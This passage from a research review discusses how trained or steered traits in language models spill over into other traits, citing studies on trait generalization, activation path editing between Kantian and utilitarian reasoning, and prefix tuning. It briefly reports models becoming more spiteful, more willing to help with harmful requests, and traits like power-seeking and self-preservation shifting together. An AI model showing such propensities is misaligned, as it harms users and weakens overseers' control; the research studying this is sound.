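In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 24 traits, including spitefulness, risk-taking, and a tendency to reason in terms of virtues. They tried to strengthen each trait through instructions, worked examples, fine-tuning on 50 replies, or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for showing the trait. On average, the other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target, and the ratio was similar for every method. Some of this change is expected, since traits like power-seeking and self-preservation are related.

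Fine-tuning for cooperation also made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics made them more spiteful. Hunter and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from the training and how much from the example replies, which always show more than one trait. They didn't test steering vectors, so their figures don't show whether fine-tuning or steering is more specific.

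Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried a more targeted edit in *Where Paths Split*. They looked for places where parts of a model relevant to both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning feed into parts relevant to only one. They blocked the unwanted path, then adjusted the activation by the smallest amount that would give the two theories the requested weights, such as 70% and 30%. Unlike a fixed vector, this adjustment varies in size with the activation. They report good control over which theory the model used, but they measured this by which theory the reply named, or was about to name. A reply can begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and then argue from duty. In the terms used for bread and cruelty, their measure is closer to mention than to conduct or judgement.

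Xu and Sun suggest that an edit would have to supply what the words of an instruction supply. Prefix tuning is meant to do this by training activations that the model treats like extra words at the start of the prompt. Xu and Sun didn't test prefix tuning or any other trained edit, but the same comparison would work. A researcher could train one prefix on courageous replies and another on reckless replies to the same situations, then count the pointless risks the model takes with each.
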